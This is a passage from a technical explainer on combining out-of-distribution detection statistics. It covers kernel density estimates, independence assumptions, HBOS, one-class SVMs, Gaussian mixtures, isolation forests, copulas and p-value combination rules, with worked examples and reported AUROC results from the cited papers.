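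Scott's rule can also make the bumps too wide. According to SciPy's documentation, the KDE tends to oversmooth data with several peaks. Suppose a statistic has two tight clusters, at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation of all the values is about 1, so the rule sets the bandwidth at 0.111, more than twice the spread of either cluster. A value 0.2 from a cluster's centre is 4 of that cluster's standard deviations away, and its true log density is 8 nats below the peak, but in the KDE it is only 1.4 nats below. A few extreme training values can also widen every bump by inflating the standard deviation.

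Estimating a single density over all the statistics would require wider bumps. With 60,000 training examples, Scott's rule gives a width of 0.29 standard deviations for five statistics together, compared with 0.111 for one. SciPy's joint KDE would also fail on DoSE's three Glow statistics without further processing, because the log-likelihood is the exact sum of the other two. The points therefore lie on a plane, and SciPy's estimator doesn't support data confined to a lower-dimensional subspace.

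### Underflow, heavier tails and floors

If a program calculates a density before taking its logarithm, the density can be too small for the computer to represent. In standard double precision, a density below about e^(−745) becomes zero, and its logarithm becomes minus infinity. With 60,000 values and Scott's rule, this happens about 4.2 standard deviations beyond the outermost training value.

SciPy offers functions for both calculations. In the source code, as archived in Debian's *kde.py*, the function `pdf` returns the density itself, while `logpdf` works with logarithms throughout. The latter relies on the identity

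log Σᵢ e^(aᵢ) = a_max + log Σᵢ e^(aᵢ − a_max),

in which a_max is the largest exponent. The largest term in the new sum is e⁰ = 1, so the sum can't underflow to zero. Morningstar and colleagues mention only SciPy's default KDE and don't specify which function they called.

Minus infinity is below every finite threshold, so underflow often does no harm to the decision whether to flag an input. But all the affected inputs get the same score, so they can't be ranked. If some of them are normal inputs, they are tied with the outliers that also underflow when the AUROC is computed. And if more held-out inputs underflow than the designer is willing to flag, no finite threshold gives the desired false-alarm rate.

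Using `logpdf` fixes the arithmetic but leaves the 1,000-nat penalty in place. A kernel with heavier tails would reduce the penalty, such as the Cauchy kernel, 1/(π(1 + u²)), which falls off only as the inverse square of the distance. With the same bandwidth and 60,000 Gaussian training values, an input 5 standard deviations beyond the outermost value would score about 7 nats below the most typical value. Several mildly unusual statistics could then matter as much as one extreme one. But the kernel's wide bumps also raise the density in gaps and just outside the data, where a detector may need to be sensitive.

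A more direct solution is to set a floor, replacing any log density below some limit with that limit. In the example of five Gaussian statistics, a floor 20 nats below each statistic's peak would still let one extreme value trigger an alarm. Two extreme values would lower the sum by twice as much as one, so the score would partly reflect how many statistics are abnormal. But a floor only 5 nats below the peak would be too high, because one extreme statistic could no longer push the score past the threshold if the other four had their most typical values.

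A Gaussian can also replace the KDE. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) measure the length of the log-likelihood's gradient separately for each layer of a network. They fit a separate Gaussian to the logarithm of each layer's gradient length on held-out data, and add up the log densities. Combining the layers into one overall length would let a few dominate, since the lengths differ by orders of magnitude. Using Gaussians leaves no bandwidth to choose, and the penalty for an extreme value depends on the fitted mean and standard deviation rather than on the distance to the nearest training value. However, it requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and that shape would be a poor fit for a statistic with two clusters.

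### What independence assumes

The sum of log densities equals the log of the joint density only if the statistics are independent on normal data:

p(t₁, …, t_k) = p(t₁) · … · p(t_k).

The condition Morningstar and colleagues give, "no correlation between statistics", isn't sufficient. If T₁ follows a standard Gaussian and T₂ is its square, their correlation is zero even though T₁ determines T₂. An input with T₁ = 0 and T₂ = 4 is impossible, yet each value is fairly ordinary by itself.

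The worked example has the same weakness. Suppose the five training inputs are the pairs (1, 11), (2, 12), (3, 13), (4, 14) and (5, 15), so B is always 10 more than A. The separate densities don't capture this relationship, so a new input (1, 15) gets a score of −3.93, the same as the training input (1, 11), even though no training input combines a low A with a high B.

When statistics are dependent, the score also counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose A and B are independent statistics that follow standard Gaussian distributions on normal data, and the designer unknowingly includes A twice. An input 2.5 standard deviations out on A and average on B should score 3.1 nats below an input that is average on both, but it scores 6.3 nats below. An input 3.4 standard deviations out on B and average on A scores only 5.8 nats below. The score therefore ranks the first input as more unusual,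 although about 1 in 80 normal inputs lies at least that far out on A and only about 1 in 1,500 lies at least that far out on B.

Including A twice also makes the detector less sensitive to B. With A included once and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an input that is average on A must be about 3.0 standard deviations from the mean on B to be flagged. With A included twice, the threshold must be lower to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%, so the input must be about 3.8 standard deviations from the mean on B.

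DoSE's statistics are far from independent, since some are exact sums or differences of others. The VAE's distortion and importance-weighted likelihood may also be near-duplicates. If reconstruction quality varies much more from input to input than the rate does, it will account for most of the variation in the likelihood, and both statistics will lower the score of a poorly reconstructed input.

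Even weak dependence can add up when there are many statistics. Dauncey and colleagues report that their layer-by-layer gradient lengths are only weakly correlated, but their Glow model has 1,353 layers. If the logged lengths were jointly Gaussian and every pair had a correlation of 0.1, each pair of log densities would have a correlation of 0.01, and the variance of the sum over all layers would be 14.5 times as large as under independence. Much of the sum's variation among normal inputs would then be shared across layers, which would make a small signal in a few layers harder to see.

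The false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the independence assumption, because the designer sets the threshold from the actual scores of held-out inputs, which reflect any dependence among the statistics. If the assumption is wrong, the detector still flags about 1% of normal inputs from the same source, but it may be worse at distinguishing them from outliers. The score is best read as a ranking. A density is not a probability and can exceed 1, although Morningstar and colleagues suggest interpreting each KDE value as a probability of typicality.

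### Older detectors of the same form

Adding log densities was already an established method of anomaly detection. Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, apply it directly to the columns of a table, such as medical measurements. They build a histogram for each column and compute

HBOS(x) = Σⱼ log( 1 / histⱼ(x) ),

where histⱼ(x) is the height of the bin that contains the input's value in column j. A high score means that the input is unusual, so the sign is the reverse of DoSE's. Goldstein and Dengel compare the method to naive Bayes, a classifier that also multiplies one-dimensional probabilities as though the features were independent. They scale every histogram to a maximum height of 1 to give the columns equal weight. But in a sum of logarithms, this scaling only adds a constant to every score and doesn't change the ranking.

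Histograms treat sparse regions differently from a KDE with a single bandwidth. Their bins can all have the same width, or they can vary in width so that each normally contains the same number of values. Variable-width bins are narrow where data are dense and wide where they are sparse. Goldstein and Dengel recommend them for long-tailed or unknown distributions, because with equal widths a few bins may contain most of the data.

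HBOS was designed to find outliers within a single dataset, so every value it scores is also in the histogram. With equal-width bins, the emptiest occupied bin contains at least one of the N values and the fullest contains at most N, so no column can add more than log N to the score, or 13.8 nats for a million rows. This limit doesn't hold for new inputs, because a new value could fall in an empty bin and get an infinite score.

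The method's main advantage is speed. A KDE compares a new value with every training value, while a histogram only requires finding the right bin. On a dataset with a million rows and 15 columns, HBOS took 38 seconds. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, took 23 hours and 46 minutes.

Its accuracy depended heavily on the type of outlier. Goldstein and Dengel report these AUROCs for each method's best parameter settings, which a designer could not have identified without labelled outliers.

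| Dataset | HBOS | LOF | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Handwritten digits, global outliers | 0.921 | 0.886 | 0.989 |
| Handwritten digits, local outliers | 0.765 | 0.988 | 0.985 |

A global outlier is far from all the normal data, so at least one column often has a rare value. A local outlier is unusual only in relation to nearby points, and its value in each column may be common. HBOS did much worse on the local outliers because separate histograms can't represent which values occur together. *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (2025) describes HBOS as ideal for large datasets but limited in capturing interactions between features.

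LODA, a detector from 2016, keeps the one-dimensional histograms but changes what they measure. It draws many random sets of weights and uses each to combine about √d of the d original features into one number, called a projection. It then builds a histogram for each projection and averages the log probabilities. For a fixed number of projections, averaging gives the same ranking as adding.

A projection can reveal an unusual combination of features that their separate densities miss. In the worked example, B minus A is 10 for every training input but 14 for the input (1, 15), so a histogram of this difference would show the anomaly. Random weights won't usually produce exactly this difference, but some may come close enough to help. Glow's log-likelihood can help DoSE in the same way, so a statistic that repeats evidence may still improve detection.

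LODA's projections are not independent either, since many of them share features. But in tests on 36 datasets, LODA matched or outperformed detectors that required much more computation. One proposed explanation comes from research on naive Bayes, which can classify well despite dependent features if the effects of the dependences cancel out. This cancellation depends on the distributions of both normal and unusual inputs, so a designer with only normal data can't check for it in advance.

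## How do joint models and one-class classifiers use the dependence between statistics?

Suppose two statistics each follow a standard Gaussian distribution on normal data and have a correlation of 0.9. One input has the values (1.5, 1.5) and another has (1.5, −1.5). Each value has a log density of −2.04, so adding the log densities gives both inputs the same score, −4.09. But the two statistics usually rise and fall together, so the second input is much more unusual.

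A joint model describes the whole list of statistics at once, so it can tell these inputs apart. The simplest is a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which ranks inputs by their squared Mahalanobis distance. For two standardised statistics a and b with correlation r, that distance is

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

It is 2.4 for the first input and 45 for the second. About 31% of normal inputs lie at least as far out as the first, but only about one in six billion lie as far out as the second.

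This sensitivity comes with slightly weaker detection of inputs whose statistics deviate in the same direction. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the joint model flags an input of the form (a, −a) once a exceeds 0.68, while the sum of log densities flags it only once a exceeds 2.5. For inputs of the form (a, a), the threshold on a is still 2.5 for the sum but 3.0 for the joint model, because the joint model doesn't count the shared evidence twice.

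Whitening gives the same result in two steps. Principal component analysis (PCA) first rotates the data onto uncorrelated directions, which in this example are the sum and the difference of the statistics. Dividing the coordinate along each direction by its standard deviation gives all directions the same spread. The two inputs move to (1.54, 0) and (0, 6.71), and their ordinary distance from the centre equals their Mahalanobis distance.

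### The one-class SVM

A single Gaussian always draws an ellipse around the data. The one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced around 2000, can draw more complicated regions. It maps each list of statistics t to a point Φ(t) in a space with many more dimensions. There it looks for a flat boundary with most training examples on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible:

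minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to ⟨w, Φ(tᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w sets the boundary's direction and ρ its offset, and ξᵢ measures how far training example i falls on the wrong side. The algorithm never has to compute Φ itself. It needs only the kernel K(s, t) = ⟨Φ(s), Φ(t)⟩, and the usual choice is exp(−γ‖s − t‖²), a Gaussian bump whose width depends on γ. The solution has the form

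S(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(tᵢ, t) − ρ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

So the score is a sum of bumps, like a KDE, but the bumps can have different weights. Training examples inside the region have weight zero, and those outside it have the maximum weight, 1/(νn). Since the weights add to 1, at most νn examples can have the maximum weight, and at least νn must have nonzero weight. Therefore ν is an upper limit on the share of training examples outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that determine its shape. At ν = 1, all the weights are equal, and the score is a joint KDE minus a constant.

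The second version of DoSE uses a one-class SVM. Morningstar and colleagues whitened the statistics, because their variances differed widely, and then fitted the SVM with the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The default ν is 0.5, so the built-in boundary would reject about half of all normal inputs. A designer can avoid this by setting a threshold on held-out scores instead.

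The default kernel is very wide. With k whitened statistics, γ is 1/k, which gives a Gaussian with a standard deviation of √(k/2). For five statistics, the standard deviation is 1.6, compared with 0.29 under Scott's rule. This SVM therefore captures the overall shape of the data and smooths over small gaps. Its score also levels off at −ρ far from the data, whereas the log density of a KDE keeps falling.

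By default, PCA in scikit-learn centres and rotates the data without rescaling it, so anyone who reimplements the method has to turn on whitening. Glow's three statistics lie on a plane, so the direction perpendicular to it contains only rounding error. Whitening would inflate that error to the same variance as the real signal, so it is safer to drop the direction first.

The one-class SVM was better than separate densities on some pairs of datasets and worse on others, as these AUROCs show.

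| Training data → test data | Separate densities | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.861 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The large gain on CelebA may come from the dependence between the latent and Jacobian terms. But the two versions also differ in the width of their bumps and in how their scores behave far from the data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dependence.

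### A linear SVM on the layers of a language model

A one-class SVM can also use a linear kernel, in which case it learns only a weight for each statistic. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used this version on text. Its statistics came from BERT and RoBERTa, two 12-layer language models that represent a text as 768 numbers at each layer. For each layer ℓ, the paper computed M_ℓ(x), the squared Mahalanobis distance between a text's numbers and their average over the training texts, which requires no class labels.

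They started from a more ambitious idea, which was to fit one ellipsoid around all 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers. Its covariance matrix would have about 42 million distinct entries, far too many to optimise. So they assumed that the matrix has no entries linking different layers, which reduces the distance to

w₁M₁(x) + … + w₁₂M₁₂(x).

The method therefore models the dependence among the 768 numbers within each layer, but reduces everything between layers to 12 weights.

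The optimisation problem printed in the paper is

minimise ½‖w‖² + R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ
subject to Σ_ℓ w_ℓ M_ℓ(xᵢ) ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

This has a useless solution in which every weight, R and every ξᵢ are zero. The standard one-class SVM avoids that solution by subtracting ρ. Xu and colleagues describe their method as a linear one-class SVM, so the experiments presumably used the standard form. In that form a low weighted sum counts as unusual, so the designer has to reverse the score when the statistics are distances.

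They ran two tests. In the first, the normal texts were film reviews and the outliers came from four other collections, including newsgroup posts and image captions. In the second, the normal texts were requests to a digital assistant covering 150 purposes, and the outliers were 1,000 requests that fitted none of those purposes. The table gives AUROCs.

| Features given to the one-class SVM | Film reviews | Assistant requests |
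|---|---|---|
| BERT, best single layer (768 numbers) | 0.927 | 0.646 |
| BERT, 12 Mahalanobis distances | 0.933 | 0.767 |
| RoBERTa, best single layer (768 numbers) | 0.898 | 0.599 |
| RoBERTa, 12 Euclidean distances | 0.995 | 0.569 |
| RoBERTa, 12 Mahalanobis distances | 0.998 | 0.786 |

The best single layer was the top one for film reviews but a middle or bottom one for most of the assistant tests, so no layer was a safe choice in advance. However, the experiment doesn't show how much combining the layers contributed, because the single-layer detectors used raw features instead of a Mahalanobis distance. On the assistant requests, replacing Mahalanobis with Euclidean distances reduced the 12-layer RoBERTa detector's performance almost to chance, so the dependence within layers mattered there.

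Some outliers escaped every version. "What oil is best for chicken" passed as normal, probably because the training requests included similar questions about recipes.

### Gaussian mixtures across noise levels

A Gaussian mixture describes the data as several elliptical clusters:

f(t) = π₁ N(t; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_m N(t; μ_m, Σ_m),

where N is the Gaussian density, and each cluster has a share π, a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ. It can represent normal data that fall into separate groups, which a single Gaussian would blur together. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also use a mixture to combine their detectors on BROAD.

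The number of parameters per cluster grows roughly with the square of the number of statistics, from 65 for the centre and covariances with 10 statistics to 5,150 with 100. If a cluster contains too few examples, its covariance matrix becomes nearly singular, and tiny deviations in some directions then look very large. An exactly redundant statistic has the same effect however many examples there are.

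*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) fitted mixtures to 10 statistics from a denoising network. The network estimates the gradient of the log density with respect to the input, which shows how to change the input to make it more likely. The length of this gradient should be small for a typical input and large for an unlikely one.

The gradient's length at a single noise level is not enough to detect outliers, as their one-dimensional example shows. The normal data lie around 10, and a small, isolated cluster of outliers lies around 50. The log density is flat at the centre of both groups, so the gradient is zero there. Adding random noise to the data blurs the density. At a noise level of 20, the blur from the normal data reaches the outliers, and the gradient there points back towards 10. At a level of 10, the blur doesn't reach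 that far. But heavy noise also hides outliers close to the normal data.

Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept the gradient lengths at 10 noise levels, from 0.01 to 1 for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They compared three joint models of the resulting lists: a mixture of 2 to 20 Gaussians (with the number chosen by cross-validation), a small flow model, and one that used the distances to the five nearest training examples. The table gives the AUROCs.

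| Normal data → outliers | Mixture | Flow | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.693 |
| Brain scans, ages 9–11 → age 2 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Brain scans, ages 9–11 → age 6 | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

The nearest-neighbour method was the best of the three on CIFAR-10 and by far the worst on FashionMNIST, although the statistics were computed the same way. A designer with only normal data could not have predicted this.

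The brain scans are a more realistic test, but the older children's scans came from one research project and the younger children's from another, so differences between scanners may have helped the detector. Age probably mattered too, since detection was harder for younger children closer in age to the normal group.

Mahmood and colleagues found that adding more statistics eventually helped little. On CIFAR-10, one noise level was clearly inadequate and three were still too few, but going from 10 to 20 made little difference.

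A joint model can also take context into account. In *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2024), the same researchers divided brain scans into patches and computed each patch's gradient lengths. A flow model then estimated how likely those lengths were, given the patch's position and a summary of the whole scan. The researchers compare this to judging a face, where a brown right eye is typical, but not next to a black left eye. On scans with simulated lesions, the method found 83% of the lesions, and 96% of the regions it marked were lesions.

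### Isolation forests

An isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, builds many random trees instead of estimating a density. Each tree starts with a small random sample of training examples. It repeatedly splits them on a randomly chosen statistic, at a random value within their range, until every example is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after few splits, so a short average path across the trees indicates that an input is unusual.

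The forest can use dependence only through a sequence of splits. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, no single split isolates (1.5, −1.5), because each value is ordinary on its own. A split at 1 on the first statistic followed by a split at −1 on the second isolates it, since hardly any normal input is above 1 on the first and below −1 on the second.

Such sequences become rare as the number of statistics grows. If an outlier is unusual only in how two particular statistics combine, a path of eight splits, the usual maximum depth, has a 99% chance of using both when there are only two statistics, 31% when there are 10, and 0.5% when there are 100. The forest also can't distinguish values just outside the training range from values far beyond it, because both fall on the same side of every split.

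In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2023) tested isolation forests on text classifiers, using about 180 pairs of normal and OOD datasets in four languages, with up to 150 classes. For each input, they computed one anomaly score at every layer and passed the list of scores to a second detector. For scores that depend on the class, they fitted a separate second detector for each class and kept the lowest result, since a normal input should look ordinary for at least one class.

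They used three kinds of score at each layer: the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine similarity to the closest training example, and the integrated rank-weighted depth. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. The depth measures how central a point is by projecting the data onto many random directions, finding the share of training examples on the emptier side of the point in each, and averaging these shares. They also used the depth as a second detector, and these are some of the average AUROCs.

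| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Mean over layers | Isolation forest | Depth as second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The isolation forest beat the last layer alone with all three scores. Taking the mean was riskier, and with the Mahalanobis distance it was much worse than the last layer alone. The best result, 0.99, came from pairing cosine similarity with depth, and it exceeded the average for an oracle that always picks the best single layer. But this pairing stood out only after testing on outliers, and depth did poorly as a second detector for the Mahalanobis distance. The isolation forest would be a safer choice without outliers to test on.

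### Copulas and distribution functions

A copula separates the distribution of each statistic from the way the statistics depend on one another. Let uⱼ be the share of normal inputs with a value of at most tⱼ on statistic j. The joint log density is then

log f(t) = log f₁(t₁) + … + log f_k(t_k) + log c(u₁, …, u_k),

where c is the density of the copula. The first k terms are the familiar sum of log densities, and the last one corrects it for dependence. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the correction adds 1.9 nats for (1.5, 1.5) and subtracts 19.4 for (1.5, −1.5).

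The designer can keep a separate KDE for each statistic and add only a correction for their dependence, but must choose the correction's form. A Gaussian copula needs one correlation for each pair of statistics, or 378 for 28 statistics, and it treats very extreme values as nearly independent. If normal inputs sometimes have extreme values on several statistics together, a Gaussian copula will make those inputs look rarer than they are. Many other copulas have a single parameter and are designed for two statistics.

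Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, compared four rules, including one based on copulas, for combining 28 existing detectors for image classifiers. Each detector gives higher values to more suspicious inputs, and they required the combined rule to preserve that direction.

- **Majority vote** flags an input if at least half of the detectors do, with every detector set to the same false-alarm rate.
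- **The empirical distribution function** is the share of normal calibration inputs that score no higher than the new input on every detector at once. The rule flags an input if this share is high.
- **The copula rule** estimates the same share with a formula instead of counting.
- **Centre-outward quantiles** match the normal inputs to points on nested spheres, so that inputs matched to an outer sphere count as more extreme.

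The second and third rules use dependence very differently from a joint density. The distribution function is about 0.91 for (1.5, 1.5) and about 0.07 for (1.5, −1.5), so these rules treat the first input as more suspicious. The function cannot exceed the lowest of the separate shares. If one detector gives the highest value it has produced and another gives a median value, the result is at most 0.5, and the input would normally pass. The score is therefore high only when every detector gives a high value, whereas in a sum of log densities a single extreme value can be enough to flag an input.

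Counting also becomes unreliable with many detectors. If 10 detectors are independent, only about one normal input in a thousand lies below the median on all of them, so an estimate from a few thousand examples is based on only a few cases.

The table shows AUROCs for sets of up to four detectors. "Near" outliers, such as photographs of other kinds of objects, resemble the normal images, and "far" outliers include textures.

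| Rule | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.907 | 0.933 | 0.804 | 0.866 | 0.838 | 0.930 |
| Majority vote | 0.911 | 0.956 | 0.819 | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.942 |
| Empirical distribution function | 0.902 | 0.961 | 0.822 | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.951 |
| Copula | 0.907 | 0.967 | 0.818 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.951 |
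| Centre-outward quantiles | 0.909 | 0.965 | 0.813 | 0.890 | 0.883 | 0.945 |

The differences between the rules are mostly smaller than the gain from combining detectors at all, and even majority vote performed well. For sets of more than two detectors, the best copula was the independence copula, which multiplies the uⱼ and ignores dependence. This surprised Novello and colleagues, but the only other copula they list for larger sets is the Gaussian, so a more flexible one might have done better. They also found that using more than four detectors did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

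These results required real outliers. Novello and colleagues fitted each rule on normal data, but they used half of the benchmark's outliers to choose which detectors to combine and the other half for testing. In a further experiment, they shortlisted detectors using unrelated images as substitutes for outliers, but still made the final choice with real outliers. The copula rule then scored 0.926 on the far outliers for ImageNet-200, slightly below the best single detector.

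### Combiners trained on known outliers

If examples of outliers are available, the designer can train an ordinary classifier on the statistics. Darrin and colleagues cite an early case, the 2018 detector by Lee and colleagues that introduced the Mahalanobis distance for neural networks. It learns a linear combination of the distances at different layers, using logistic regression on labelled normal inputs and outliers:

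P(outlier) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁M₁(x) + … + w_L M_L(x))).

The weights now reflect which layers best separate these particular outliers from normal data, which a model fitted only to normal data can't learn.

A classifier trained on known outliers may learn to detect only outliers like those. Suppose that statistics A and B follow standard Gaussian distributions on normal data, and all the known outliers have A near +5 and an ordinary B. Logistic regression will give A a large positive weight and B almost none. It would then score a new outlier with A at −5 as more normal than any normal input, and it would miss one with B at 10. A density fitted to normal data would flag both. Morningstar and colleagues give this as a reason for not training on outliers, since a model can overfit to one OOD dataset and make confident mistakes on another.

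The brain-scan study offers an example, although its classifier works on images directly. Mahmood and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the scans of 9- to 11-year-olds from those of 1-year-olds. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.648 for 2-year-olds and 0.815 for 6-year-olds. The Gaussian mixture, trained without any younger children, scored 0.997 and 0.950. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because the researchers treated low confidence in either class as the sign of an outlier for ages absent from its training data. A 2-year-old whom the network confidently classified as a 1-year-old therefore counted as normal.

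*COOD* (Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2024) used a more flexible combiner for classifiers that identify species in photographs. It computed 19 statistics, including class probabilities, distances to similar training images, and the distance between two classifiers' answers in the biological family tree. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, learned to separate correctly classified normal images from everything else. The table compares the share of outliers detected by the random forest and by the classifier's maximum class probability, at a threshold that flags 1% of correctly classified images.

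| Normal images | Outliers | Maximum probability | COOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad groups of organisms | ImageNet pictures without organisms | 19.3% | 85.8% |
| Norwegian vertebrates | Norwegian non-vertebrates | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| Norwegian vertebrates | Vertebrates not found in Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| iNaturalist species | ImageNet pictures without organisms | 54.3% | 83.3% |

The false-alarm rate over all normal images is higher than 1%, because the threshold was set without the normal images that the species classifier got wrong. COOD flagged many of these too, so the rate for the first row is about 2.6% of all normal images. Hogeweg and colleagues consider it useful to flag these images, since they are often blurred or otherwise poor.

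The training and test outliers also came from the same collections. The first test used 5,792 of the 28,801 ImageNet pictures without organisms, which matches the stated split of 80% for training and 20% for testing. The results therefore measure how well COOD recognises new pictures from familiar collections. Measuring how it handles unfamiliar kinds of outlier would require leaving a whole collection, such as the non-vertebrates, out of training and then testing on it.

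## When is it better to combine p-values than densities?

Combining p-values is better when the designer knows which direction is suspicious, as is often the case. For example, only a large Mahalanobis distance suggests an outlier, but a density fitted to normal data also penalises unusually small distances because they are rare. A p-value is the probability that a normal input would give a value at least as extreme as the one observed, and the designer can choose which direction counts as extreme.

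### From a statistic to a p-value

Nobody knows the exact distribution of a deep model's statistics, so detectors estimate p-values by counting. Suppose high values are suspicious, and 30 of 1,000 held-out inputs have a value at least as high as the new input's. The p-value is then 0.03. Adding 1 to both counts, to include the new input itself, gives 31/1,001, or 0.031, and keeps the p-value above zero.

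On in-distribution inputs, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the units or shape of the original statistic. This puts a gradient length and a log-likelihood on the same scale. P-values also don't require choosing a bandwidth, as kernel density estimates do.

P-values computed by counting held-out examples can't distinguish between values beyond the most extreme held-out one. Bergamin and colleagues held out 3,000 images for models trained on CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST. Their printed formula gives any value beyond the held-out range a p-value of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Adding 1 to both the count and the total would make the smallest possible p-value 1/3,001, whose logarithm is −8.0. One extreme statistic could then contribute at most 8 nats, whereas DoSE's KDE can subtract 1,000.

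A one-sided p-value counts only one tail of the distribution. If only low likelihoods are treated as suspicious, the house numbers that a CIFAR-10 model assigns high likelihoods will mostly get p-values near 1. A two-sided p-value finds the share of normal inputs in each tail, takes the smaller share and doubles it, so it is small for both unusually high and unusually low values. Typicality instead measures the distance from the average log-likelihood, so only large distances are suspicious.

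Density, two-sided p-values and distance from the mean can disagree about how unusual a value is. Suppose a statistic follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose density is highest at zero and falls as the value increases. A value of 0.01 has a density close to the peak, so it looks typical. But only 1% of normal inputs have a lower value, so the two-sided p-value is 0.02. The distance from the mean is 0.99, and about 15% of normal inputs are at least that far away.

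P-values also miss gaps in the data. If normal values form two tight clusters, at −1 and +1, half of them lie on each side of 0. A value of 0 therefore has a two-sided p-value of 1, the least suspicious possible, even though no normal input has a value near it. Using the density instead would flag this value, because the density is low there.

### A density depends on the scale

Let T be uniform between 0 and 1 on normal data. Its density is 1 everywhere in that range, so the values 0.1 and 0.9 are equally typical. Now suppose that the designer records U = T² instead. The density of U is

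f(u) = 1 / (2√u).

The first input now has the value 0.01 and a density of 5, and the second has the value 0.81 and a density of 0.56. Their log densities differ by 2.2 nats, although neither the inputs nor the information about them has changed. The one-sided p-values stay the same, because the 10% of normal inputs with T ≥ 0.9 are the same inputs that have U ≥ 0.81.

In general, if an increasing function g transforms the statistic, the log density becomes

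log f_U(g(t)) = log f_T(t) − log g′(t).

A change of units only adds a constant, but any curved transformation, such as a square or a logarithm, changes the ranking.

Suppose the logarithm of a gradient's length follows a standard Gaussian distribution. If the designer uses the density of this logarithm, inputs 3 standard deviations above and below the mean both have a log density 4.5 nats below the peak. If the designer uses the density of the length itself, the log density is 8.0 nats below its peak for the input with the long gradient, but only 2.0 nats below for the one with the short gradient. This makes the detector much less sensitive to short gradients, perhaps without the designer noticing.

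*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) uses the change-of-variables formula to show that the density ranking depends on how the data are represented, however good the model is. The paper therefore recommends building prior knowledge into the detector explicitly. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an extreme example, in which normal data follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the anomalies have high values. Passing every value through the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function makes the normal data uniform between 0 and 1, so no region in that range has a low density and a density-based search fails.

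This is the same transformation that produces a one-sided p-value, apart from the choice of tail. The anomalies are still easy to find at one end of the range, but only if the detector is set in advance to check that end.

### Four ways to combine p-values

Let p₁, …, p_m be the p-values of one input, with small values suspicious.

- **Fisher's method** adds their logarithms: X² = −2 (ln p₁ + … + ln p_m). For independent p-values, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom on normal data.
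- **Stouffer's method** converts each p-value to the Gaussian value with the same tail probability, zⱼ = Φ⁻¹(pⱼ), and computes Z = (z₁ + … + z_m)/√m. For independent p-values, Z follows a standard Gaussian distribution.
- **Tippett's method** uses only the smallest p-value. The combined p-value is 1 − (1 − min pⱼ)^m, a formula that *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) gives for two tests.
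- **Simes' method** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the l-th by m/l, and takes the lowest result.

Stouffer's method comes from a 1949 study of American soldiers. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (Cousins, 2007) reports that the study specified it in a footnote.

Suppose an input has p-values of 0.02 and 0.40. In Fisher's method, their logarithms are −3.91 and −0.92, so X² is 9.66. A chi-squared variable with 4 degrees of freedom exceeds that with probability 0.047. In Stouffer's method, the Gaussian values are −2.05 and −0.25, so Z is −1.63 and the combined p-value is 0.051. Tippett's method gives 1 − 0.98² = 0.040. Simes' method takes the smaller of 2 × 0.02 and 0.40, which is also 0.040. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, every method except Stouffer's flags this input as out-of-distribution.

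Other pairs separate the rules more clearly.

| P-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Tippett | Simes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.40 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.116 | 0.060 |
| 0.001 and 0.90 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

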